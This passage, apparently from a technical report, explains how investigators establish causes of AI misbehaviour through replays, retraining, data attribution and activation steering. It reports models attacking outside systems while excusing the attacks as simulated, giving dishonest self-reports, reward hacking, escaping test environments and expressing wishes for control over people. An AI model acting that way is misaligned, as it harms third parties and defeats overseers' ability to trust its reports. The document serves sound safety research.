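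The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in the 25 samples with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model more often called the maintainer simulated and gave more invalid justifications. This trend is the researchers' best evidence against a fixed habit. New evidence does not explain the change. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged that what the attacker had seen counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 samples, was neutral in 6, and supported a link in only 1.

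Anthropic found a similar drift in its own incident. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers shortly after it committed to the upload. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went public.

A growing bias fits motivated reasoning, but it also fits a model staying consistent with its own earlier text, which by then contains hundreds of references to a simulation. Compaction replaces that text with a summary, so it should help to distinguish the two explanations. In Anthropic's incident the results were mixed, with acknowledgement dropping to almost nothing after the first compaction and rising to about 40% after the second.

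A sharper test would make it convenient for Mythos 5 to conclude that its targets are real. Researchers could set an exercise whose rules permit work only on real, consenting systems and forbid any contact with mock-ups. If the model then argued that doubtful targets were real, it would be reasoning toward whichever conclusion let it continue. If it still called them simulations, habit would be the better explanation.

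Even if the reasoning is motivated, it may not be what causes the attacks. Mythos 5 attacked as often when it would have called the attack harmful, if asked, as when it would have excused it, so the attacks don't seem to depend on the excuse. The model may not think about harm at all while it works. Across the models that attacked in the replay, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs. An investigator could ask the model during the run, just before the harmful step, whether the step is harmful, and count how often it goes ahead. Anthropic did something similar when Mythos 5 had admitted a chance of real harm, asking it why it was continuing. The model stopped or reduced its actions in 7% of cases and retracted the admission in 56%.

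The simulated setting limits all of these results. During a replay, a model may correctly say that it is in a simulation, and it may then behave differently than it would towards real people. AISI left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of its main replay results for this reason. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of replays whether its tool results were simulated. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figure comes from the model's written reasoning, and the researchers list heavy reliance on the models' own words among the study's weaknesses.

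### How well models report their own reasons

The same investigations show how much a model's account of itself depends on circumstances unrelated to the truth. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of it real. During the incident, the original model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real in its reasoning. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer the question and the original often did not address it. But the original left the question unaddressed in only 27% of the actions. In another 72%, it described the output as part of a simulation.

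How an investigator asks also affects the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that the target was real. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%, so at least one of those answers was not an honest report.

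A model's admissions deserve as much suspicion as its denials. Opus 4.7 usually claimed to have authorisation, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. The research model admitted at least some bias in every answer, but the question had already described the bias and asked whether it was one. These admissions agree with other evidence, but by themselves they mostly show that models tend to give the answer a leading question suggests.

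The AISI researchers ran into the same difficulty. Six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. An investigator who had asked only the second question would have reported a much smaller problem.

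Stated intentions were no more reliable. Anthropic asked its research model whether it would continue with the task if it knew for certain the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it then continued, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less sure of its resampling and its inconclusive look at the models' internal activity. That ranking is reasonable for finding out what a model was doing, but it seems backwards for finding out why, because the July explanation came from reading the reasoning and the replays did much to overturn it. Anthropic also has the most confidence in results that compare conditions, since a grading model that is too strict or too lenient will usually err in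 the same direction in both conditions.

A model's explanation is still a good source of possible causes, and AISI used it as one. Some of the 16 clarifications removed or corrected the details that Mythos 5 had cited as proof of a simulation. If those details had been its real reasons for attacking, attacks should have become rarer, but they did not.

The reasons models give for holding back need to be tested in the same way. In a wider AISI evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. In the other runs, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, whereas Opus 5's mostly cited scope or harm. If the obstacles held Mythos 5 back, removing them from the simulation should raise its rate well above 60%, while the same change should make little difference to Opus 5.

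## Proving a cause in the training data

Replaying an incident can show what information a model responds to, but not how training led it to respond that way. To test a training-level cause, the developer has to switch the suspected data or reward off and on, training the model again each time, a method called counterfactual retraining.

Suppose the shop's developer blames the false refund promises on sample answers from a support desk with a generous policy. For the "off" test, the developer repeats the fine-tuning without those answers and counts the false promises. For the "on" test, it adds the answers to the training of a model that behaves well and was trained without them. If the developer suspects a reward instead, it repeats the reinforcement learning without that reward, then adds the reward to a run that lacked it.

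Keeping everything else the same is harder with training data than with a system prompt. If the sample answers make up a tenth of the data, removing them makes training a tenth shorter, which alone may change the model's behavior. The developer can replace them with other data, but the choice of replacement determines which cause is tested. Using answers from a stricter support desk tests whether the generosity of the original answers matters, while using cooking recipes tests whether refund conversations of any kind matter. It also helps to remove an equally large random portion of the data instead and see whether that changes the failure too.

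### Why one retraining is not enough

Random numbers set the starting values of new weights and the order of the training examples. A single number, the seed, determines them all, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) therefore uses repeat runs that differ only in their seed as the control for every other comparison. In its experiments, the variation between such runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling variation that published error bars usually cover.

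Suppose a failure rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the suspected data adds 5 points. With one run trained on the data and one trained without it, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of 5 × √2 ≈ 7.1 points. In about a quarter of such pairs, the data would appear to *reduce* the failure rate. If the data had no effect, nearly half of the pairs would still differ by 5 points or more.

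The number of runs needed in each condition is about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)² = 2 × 7.84 × (5 / 5)² ≈ 16

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the effect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The developer would have to train 32 models, and detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many. A standard deviation of 5 points is realistic for fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on one language task, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

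Using the same seeds in both conditions can reduce the number of runs needed. If runs that share a seed tend to go well or badly together, with a correlation of 0.5, about 8 pairs are enough. Small effects still require many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used shared seeds to measure how removing a single training example affects GPT-2 small, a tiny model by today's standards. Doing this for 50 examples took 2,550 runs, because each of 50 seeds needed one run with all the data and 50 that each left out one example.

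Averaging over seeds can also hide the effect that matters. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. In one of its examples, removing a data point shifts the average output only modestly but makes the outputs vary much more from run to run. A developer would care about data that ruined one model in ten, even if the average hardly changed.

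All these tests evaluate a training recipe, but an incident involves one particular model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) proposes holding the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so that any difference between the original model and its rerun comes from the data. One rerun then shows whether the removed examples caused the failure in that model, provided that the developer recorded every random choice. If training is unstable, however, removing almost any examples can produce a different model, so the developer still needs reruns with randomly chosen examples removed for comparison.

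### Estimating influence without retraining

A training set may hold billions of examples, and nobody can retrain once for each. Training data attribution estimates their effects from the finished model instead. The best-known approach uses influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. An influence function estimates how the model's handling of one output would change if training had left out one example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

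I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

- z is a training example, z′ is the output to explain, and θ* is the full set of weights in the finished model.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the model considers a text unlikely.
- ∇L(θ*, z) is the gradient for the training example. It lists, for every weight, how fast the loss on that example changes as the weight changes.
- H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss around θ*. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull of the missing example into an estimate of how far the weights would move. They move a long way where the loss is flat and very little where it is steep.
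- ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ converts that movement into a change in the loss on the output.

For a model with one weight, gradients of 3 for the example and 2 for the output, and a curvature of 6, the score is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. If the model had 1,000 training examples, removing this one would raise the loss on the output by about 1/1,000. A positive score therefore means the example made the output more likely.

The derivation requires that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers of language models usually stop training well before that, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian is also far too large to invert, so every practical method approximates it. By 2023 Grosse and colleagues had applied one such approximation, EK-FAC, to large language models, and *TRAK* (2023) had introduced another, which treats the model as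 linear and compresses its gradients with random projections. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that treating the model as linear adds a lot of error, but that TRAK can still separate very influential examples from unimportant ones unless the gradients are compressed too much.

The standard check on such estimates is the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out step by step. In outline, the tester does the following:

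1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example half of it each time.
2. Train a model on each subset, ideally with several seeds, and measure how it handles the output in question.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The sum is the predicted result.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by actual result, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

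The score is the average of this correlation over many outputs. A score of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, and 0 means it is no better than a guess.

Seed variation makes a good method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, derive the size of the distortion for ordinary correlations:

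measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. The estimated λ for a small image classifier is 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. λ was much lower in the two language tasks, at 0.19 and 0.39. Estimating the seed variance and correcting for it matched the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. The test still takes so much computation that researchers use it mainly on small models.

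A high score means that a method predicts the effect of removing a random half of the training data, but an investigator wants to remove one suspicious batch, which may have a quite different effect.

### How accurate the estimates are on larger models

The best recent result comes from Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, which follows the effect of each example through the whole training run instead of estimating it from the finished model. They tested it on Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, by fine-tuning repeatedly with a random 1% of the data missing. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while older methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that the underlying calculation takes roughly as much compute as one training run. That is far less than thousands of retrainings would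 take, but MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, and many standard procedures are not smooth.

Methods that need less computation do worse, particularly when many examples taught the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-weight model invented facts so that they would know which documents had taught it each one. TRAK found about 90% of these documents when each fact came from one document, but fewer than 10% when each came from 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that only resembled the question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented facts had distinctive names.

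The usual loss is part of the problem, because its gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct word. Once a model has learned a fact and predicts the key word with 99% confidence, this factor cuts the word's contribution to a hundredth. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and scored each document by only its strongest words, which raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The original failure is still worrying for an incident investigator, because bad behavior usually comes from many similar examples rather than one.

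Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the training examples that three influence methods ranked highest contained the grammatical construction or fact being traced. To confirm where a model had learned it, they trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without that construction or fact. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact, and the kind of relevance varied with the method and model size.

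*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. A developer can guard against this by naming the method before seeing any scores and then retraining without the top-ranked examples. In 8D terms, those examples are a candidate cause, which the retraining tests.

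### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training on a narrow kind of bad data can damage a model's behaviour almost everywhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then answered questions unrelated to code by talking about harming people and taking over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

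The controls make this a good on-and-off test. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not in itself the cause. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also did not appear when the training examples included a statement that the insecure code was for educational purposes. The cause is therefore narrower than insecure code in general and depends on how the training examples present the code.

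Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the headline rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after the fact, and that the rate was 6% on the 48 preregistered questions. They still reproduced the effect on GPT-4o. They then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared the results on a ten-point alignment scale. Only two models showed the effect on both seeds, and three showed it on one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between secure and insecure training was 2.06 points with one seed and a statistically insignificant 0.99 with the other, so a team with only one run could have reported either result.

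Both consistent cases had more than 200 billion weights. A developer who tried the insecure code on a small model to save money might well have wrongly ruled it out as the cause. But when Paulo and colleagues trained models on wrong advice about careers, education and cars, every model they tested became misaligned, including ones with only about a billion weights. Misalignment in a small model is therefore useful evidence that the data is at fault, but its absence doesn't rule out the data as the cause in a large model.

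The amount of training also matters. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, Schreiber and Goldstein found no misalignment after 8 of 40 training steps, though the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. Longer training on the same data did produce misalignment, so the data was sufficient to cause it only when combined with enough training.

Paulo and colleagues then asked which of the bad examples were responsible. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on wrong career advice, which made 45% of its answers to the test questions misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. They trained each version 12 times, using four sets of starting values and three data orders.

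| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |

The attribution scores were informative, since the random removal changed almost nothing. But if removing the most influential fifth never caused a misaligned answer, its probability of necessity was only about (0.45 − 0.40) / 0.45 ≈ 0.11. For the whole data set, that probability is close to 1, because the model was rarely misaligned before fine-tuning. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them. With so much redundancy, removing suspect examples in small batches could make each batch seem harmless, as with the overlapping faults in Claude Code.

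Training on good examples afterwards is not a clean way to turn the cause off either, because the failure may disappear with one kind of prompt and remain with another. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. The model passed the standard questions almost perfectly. With a system prompt about coding, misaligned answers were ten times as common, though still only 0.41%.

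By the on-and-off standard, these experiments are strong proof that narrow bad data can cause broad misalignment in GPT-4o and some other models. They were not designed to explain an incident, so they do not show that such data caused any particular one. To prove that, an investigator would have to find similar data in the failed model's training and retrain that model without it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

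The first difficulty is finding the data responsible, because it may look harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that a model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining replies and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than before, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

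Nief and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 number lists per data set. In one setting, a student model whose teacher model favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. The effect largely disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. With an empty prompt, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all the model's weights, and appeared only with LoRA, a technique that uses less compute and trains a small add-on to the weights while leaving the originals unchanged.

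Some researchers conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, but other results suggest that it is harder to dismiss. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026) reports that a preference passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even text that contradicted it. A preference for dolphins grew by 19.1 percentage points with unrelated text and 18.1 with contradictory text. Earlier work had suggested that teacher and student must start from the same weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer without shared starting weights, training text, size or architecture.

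The experiments also show that when a team repeats a test, it must vary the right source of randomness. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student. Training sixteen students on the same list of numbers would therefore measure the effect of that list precisely but give a poor estimate of the teacher's effect.

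An investigator cannot rule out training data as the cause of a failure just by reading it. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data to stop its model from mentioning goblins. If another model with the same habit wrote some of the remaining text, the filter might leave part of the cause in place. Records of which model wrote which data would help the investigator more than searching the text again.

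Attribution ignores meaning, so it seems like a natural substitute for reading the training data, but its results have varied by trait and model. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested it with ten training runs per condition. The attribution method EK-FAC worked well on a three-billion-weight model when the trait was a liking for dogs, and training on the top-ranked 30% of the number lists produced the full effect. It worked less well for elephants, and on another model, rankings of whole lists were useless for most animals. The researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences.

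A different approach came closer to a proper "off" test. Schrodi and colleagues had found that teachers with different favourite animals write lists that differ only at a few scattered positions. When training skipped those positions, most of the transfer disappeared. Together with the original procedure, this turns the effect on and off in the laboratory. It shows that clean-looking data can carry a trait, but finding the positions requires a second teacher without the trait, which an investigator may not have. None of these experiments shows that a released model acquired its behaviour this way.

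### Pretraining on text about misbehaving AI

One popular theory is that AI models misbehave because the internet is full of stories in which they do. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models of 6.9 billion weights that differed mainly in how much of their training text was about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

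Each test question describes a dilemma and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers based the synthetic documents on one set of questions and held back a second set to see whether any effect carried over to it.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions behind the documents | Misaligned choices, questions kept back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
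| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The third row is the "on" test of the theory, and it provides weak evidence. Misalignment rose 6 points on the questions the documents were based on and did not rise on the others. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on documents about bad AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one.

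The "off" test in the second row gives a larger effect, but the filter removed much more than stories of misbehaviour. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI. The drop could come from removing those stories, or it could occur because the model learned little about AI and has less to draw on when it plays an AI.

Each row also comes from a single training run, because each run used about 20,000 hours of computing time on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The published error bars measure variation across eight wordings of the questions, but they don't measure variation across random seeds. If results varied by 5 points between seeds, chance could easily explain a difference of 6 points and might explain one of 14, but the fall from 45% to 9% would be far larger than chance would produce. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining is fairly stable across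 seeds, which would make the smaller differences more believable.

The best-supported finding is therefore that text about well-behaved AI works as a remedy, reducing this model's misaligned choices. The benefit survived the later training. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. That does not show that text about bad AI caused the original 45%. The study makes it plausible that pretraining text can contribute to misalignment, but it does not show whether such text did so in any commercial model.

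Sixteen runs in each of two conditions would take about 640,000 chip-hours. Repeating only the last stage would take less computing. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents in a short extra stage at the end, about a billion tokens (word fragments) after 550 billion. After the later training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for documents spread throughout. A developer could repeat a stage this short many times. The repeats would measure chance variation in the last stage only, but that is enough to test whether data added there has an effect.

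### Anthropic's search for the origin of biased reasoning

Only one case here began with a real failure and worked backwards. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause.

It first built 12 test scenarios, ran each five times per model and had another model grade the bias from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 6, Mythos 5 about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 below 2. Mythos 5 did no worse on the test than most of its predecessors, although Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. The bias may have been common for years but needed an unusual situation to do damage, or the test may miss what was peculiar to Mythos 5. Investigators would look for the origin in different places depending on which explanation is right.

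Anthropic then used a classifier to search Mythos 5's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. It flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of attempts early in training, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% near the end. In other recent models the rate fell or stayed roughly level. Most commonly, in 42% of flagged attempts, the model argued that the tests would not check for a violation. It used the excuse that the situation was not real in only 0.5% of flagged attempts. On certain computer tasks, Mythos 5 gave that excuse for reckless or dishonest acts in 0.65% of attempts early in training and 0.14% late in training, more often than most other recent models did.

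The rate should have risen if the rewards had been teaching the bias, so this is evidence against the simplest explanation. But it is only passive evidence, because the rate would also stay level if the rewards were maintaining a habit that would otherwise have disappeared. The mild cases may also have little to do with the severe one, as Anthropic acknowledges. In Opus 5, the average bias score was already about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning and fell to 1.7 by the end. This suggests that the bias began in pretraining, fine-tuning or early reinforcement learning, at least in that model.

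Attribution would be of limited help with reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training material and removing one attempt changes the attempts that follow. Methods designed for a fixed data set leave out this part of the effect, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains, and only retraining captures it.

Anthropic did retrain a model, but to test a preventive measure. Some of its training tasks are impossible by design and reward the model for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and one without, and released the version without them because employees found it more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Its training also included a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so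 even a larger difference would not have shown that the missing tasks were the cause.

In a later, cleaner experiment, Anthropic started a second training run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning. The average bias score at that point was about 5.2. The second run used a broader set of alignment tasks and ended at about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model, which had continued from the same checkpoint.

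This is an active test, and it supports the claim that such tasks reduce biased reasoning, but Anthropic appears to have trained each branch only once. The 12 "seeds" seem to be test scenarios, not repeated training runs, so the result has no measure of chance variation between runs. The test also used a wider collection of tasks than the one Anthropic had left out of Mythos 5. Anthropic's statement that leaving out those tasks "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual misalignment is reasonable because it includes the word "likely".

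Even a perfect version of this experiment would not reveal where the bias came from, just as a missing sprinkler helps explain why a fire spread but not what started it. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in its tasks, drives the related habit of breaking out of test environments. To test this, it ran something like an "on" test. It trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking and put it in a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. So training on flawed tasks can produce a model that attacks outsiders, but the experiment does not show that flawed tasks caused Mythos 5 to do so.

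Anthropic still has the midway checkpoint, so it could test its explanation more directly by training new branches from it. Four branches would be enough to separate the effects of the two changes it made to Mythos 5: one with both the early alignment tasks and the penalty for asking questions, one with neither, and one with each alone. Each branch would need several seeds, because the difference in Anthropic's first comparison was within the normal variation between runs.

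## Proving a cause in learned representations

Few developers can afford to retrain a large model dozens of times to test one suspected cause. Researchers can instead search the failed model for the learned representation that leads to the failure, then weaken or strengthen it while the model runs. If the shop's chatbot promised refunds because of a learned representation of a generous shop, suppressing that representation should stop the promises.

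### How researchers find a representation

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. If a is the list of activations and d is a concept's direction, with length 1, the dot product a · d measures how strongly the concept is present at that token.

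The simplest way to find a direction is to compare two groups of texts, as Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did with the persona vectors they introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a plain-language description of a character trait. It collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that do not, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. Later researchers extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions, and found that they could combine them arithmetically.

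Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that tells the two groups apart from their activations alone. Its accuracy shows whether the activations contain the information. Either method can detect the wrong feature. If most of the false refund promises went to angry customers, the direction may represent anger instead of false promises.

Both methods also require the investigator to know what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items latents or features, and each has its own direction. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 can be active at any token. The latents have no labels in advance, so researchers name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what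 it represents.

Everything so far is passive evidence. It shows that a pattern accompanies the failure, as a worksheet might show that leaks accompany square-cornered gaskets.

### How researchers test it

The active test changes the activations while the model is running and lets it finish its answer. Ablation removes the representation. In the common version, the researcher resets the reading to its average over many ordinary texts, ā · d, and leaves all other directions alone:

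a_new = a − ((a − ā) · d) d

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction, or subtracts it if α is negative:

a_new = a + α d

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. An engineer could run the chatbot on two similar conversations, one in which it promises a refund and one in which it doesn't, then copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second. If the promise then appears in the second run, the copied activations contained what caused it.

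| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe or difference of averages | Texts with and without the trait | One direction | The direction stands for something that merely accompanies the trait |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | Millions of candidate directions | The dictionary lacks the concept, or the researchers misname it |
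| Ablation | A direction and prompts that produce the failure | The failure rate without it | Other parts of the model make up for the loss |
| Steering | A direction, a strength and prompts | The failure rate with more or less of it | Too much strength creates a state the model never reaches by itself |
| Activation patching | A run that fails and a run that does not | The places that carry the failure across | The copied activations carry other information too |

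Ablation tests whether the representation is necessary, and upward steering tests whether it is sufficient.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, is the strongest case of this kind. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a search in five steps:

1. The researchers ran GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning on 44 questions that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and measured how much each latent's average activation had risen.
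2. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest rise.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same moderate strength, and kept the 40 that made it misbehave most.
4. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, and used the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.
5. They selected the ten latents with the strongest control over misalignment and read the texts that activated them.

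The most powerful latent, number 10, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. In chats, it was most active on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. OpenAI called it the "toxic persona".

The passive evidence was unusually clear. Fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code raised the latent's activation, and the size of the rise separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. GPT-4o fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data was a useful Is-Not entry. It gave some misaligned answers, but many of its answers were incoherent, and the latent was not very active. OpenAI concluded that this was probably a different effect, which an investigator who counted only misaligned answers would have missed.

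OpenAI then used steering to turn the suspected cause on and off. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over the lives of all people. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made them behave better. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that this almost completely suppressed the misalignment in the model that had learned insecure code, but not in the one that had learned bad legal advice. Something besides this latent was evidently also producing bad answers in the legal model.

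Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), an outside group, obtained similar results from a comparable search on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rate of such answers.

The evidence is weaker than the word "control" in the paper's title might suggest. The ten best latents out of 1,000 will look somewhat better on the questions used to pick them than on new ones. OpenAI acknowledges this kind of selection effect when it compares groups of latents. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the results, though, because the same latents worked in several models trained on different data.

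The latent can also be active without the failure. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests, and the model scored 0% on the misalignment questions even though the toxic persona latent was more active than in a comparison model. The same happened when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad. Higher activation may therefore be a useful early warning, but it does not prove that the model misbehaves.

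### Latents that drive a failure and latents that hold it back

Fine-tuning on bad advice also made some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes one that is most active at the marker opening each assistant reply. Strengthening this "assistant persona" latent cut misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Subtracting the toxic persona left more misalignment.

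Strengthening such latents can correct misalignment, but this does not prove that their loss caused it. When OpenAI weakened them in the original GPT-4o, many of those that were best at correcting misalignment produced little of it. OpenAI therefore distinguishes latents that drive misalignment from latents that protect against it. An investigator who tested only whether an intervention stops the failure could not tell them apart, because strengthening a protective latent and weakening a harmful one both stop it.

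*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) points out that the latents that changed most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour. Step 2 may therefore discard the real cause before anybody tests it. The search also requires a healthy version of the model for comparison, which an investigator may not have.

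Their alternative uses only the failing model. They sample several answers to the same prompt, some with the failure and some without, and estimate what ablating each latent would do to each answer. Running 2 million ablations would take too long, so they approximate the resulting change in the loss:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations instead of the weights. Suppose a latent's activation is 3, its average is 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2. Then δ = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Resetting the latent to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4, making that answer about a third less likely (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67).

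The gradient in the formula shows how much a latent could matter, and the second factor shows how far the latent was from its normal level in this conversation. A latent with a steep gradient but a normal level could cause this kind of failure but didn't cause this one. Steering finds such latents as readily as the actual cause, so a report on a particular incident also needs the second factor.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model with emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top hundred latents ranked by attribution included more that could steer the failure than the top hundred ranked by change in activation. The researchers also plotted the typical effect of random latents, a control that every steering result should have.

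The same latent ranked first in both models. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. It is most active on heated political argument, and the researchers call it "provocative". A report on either failure could truthfully name this latent without explaining why one model turned malicious and the other agreed too readily.

### Why a passed test can still mislead

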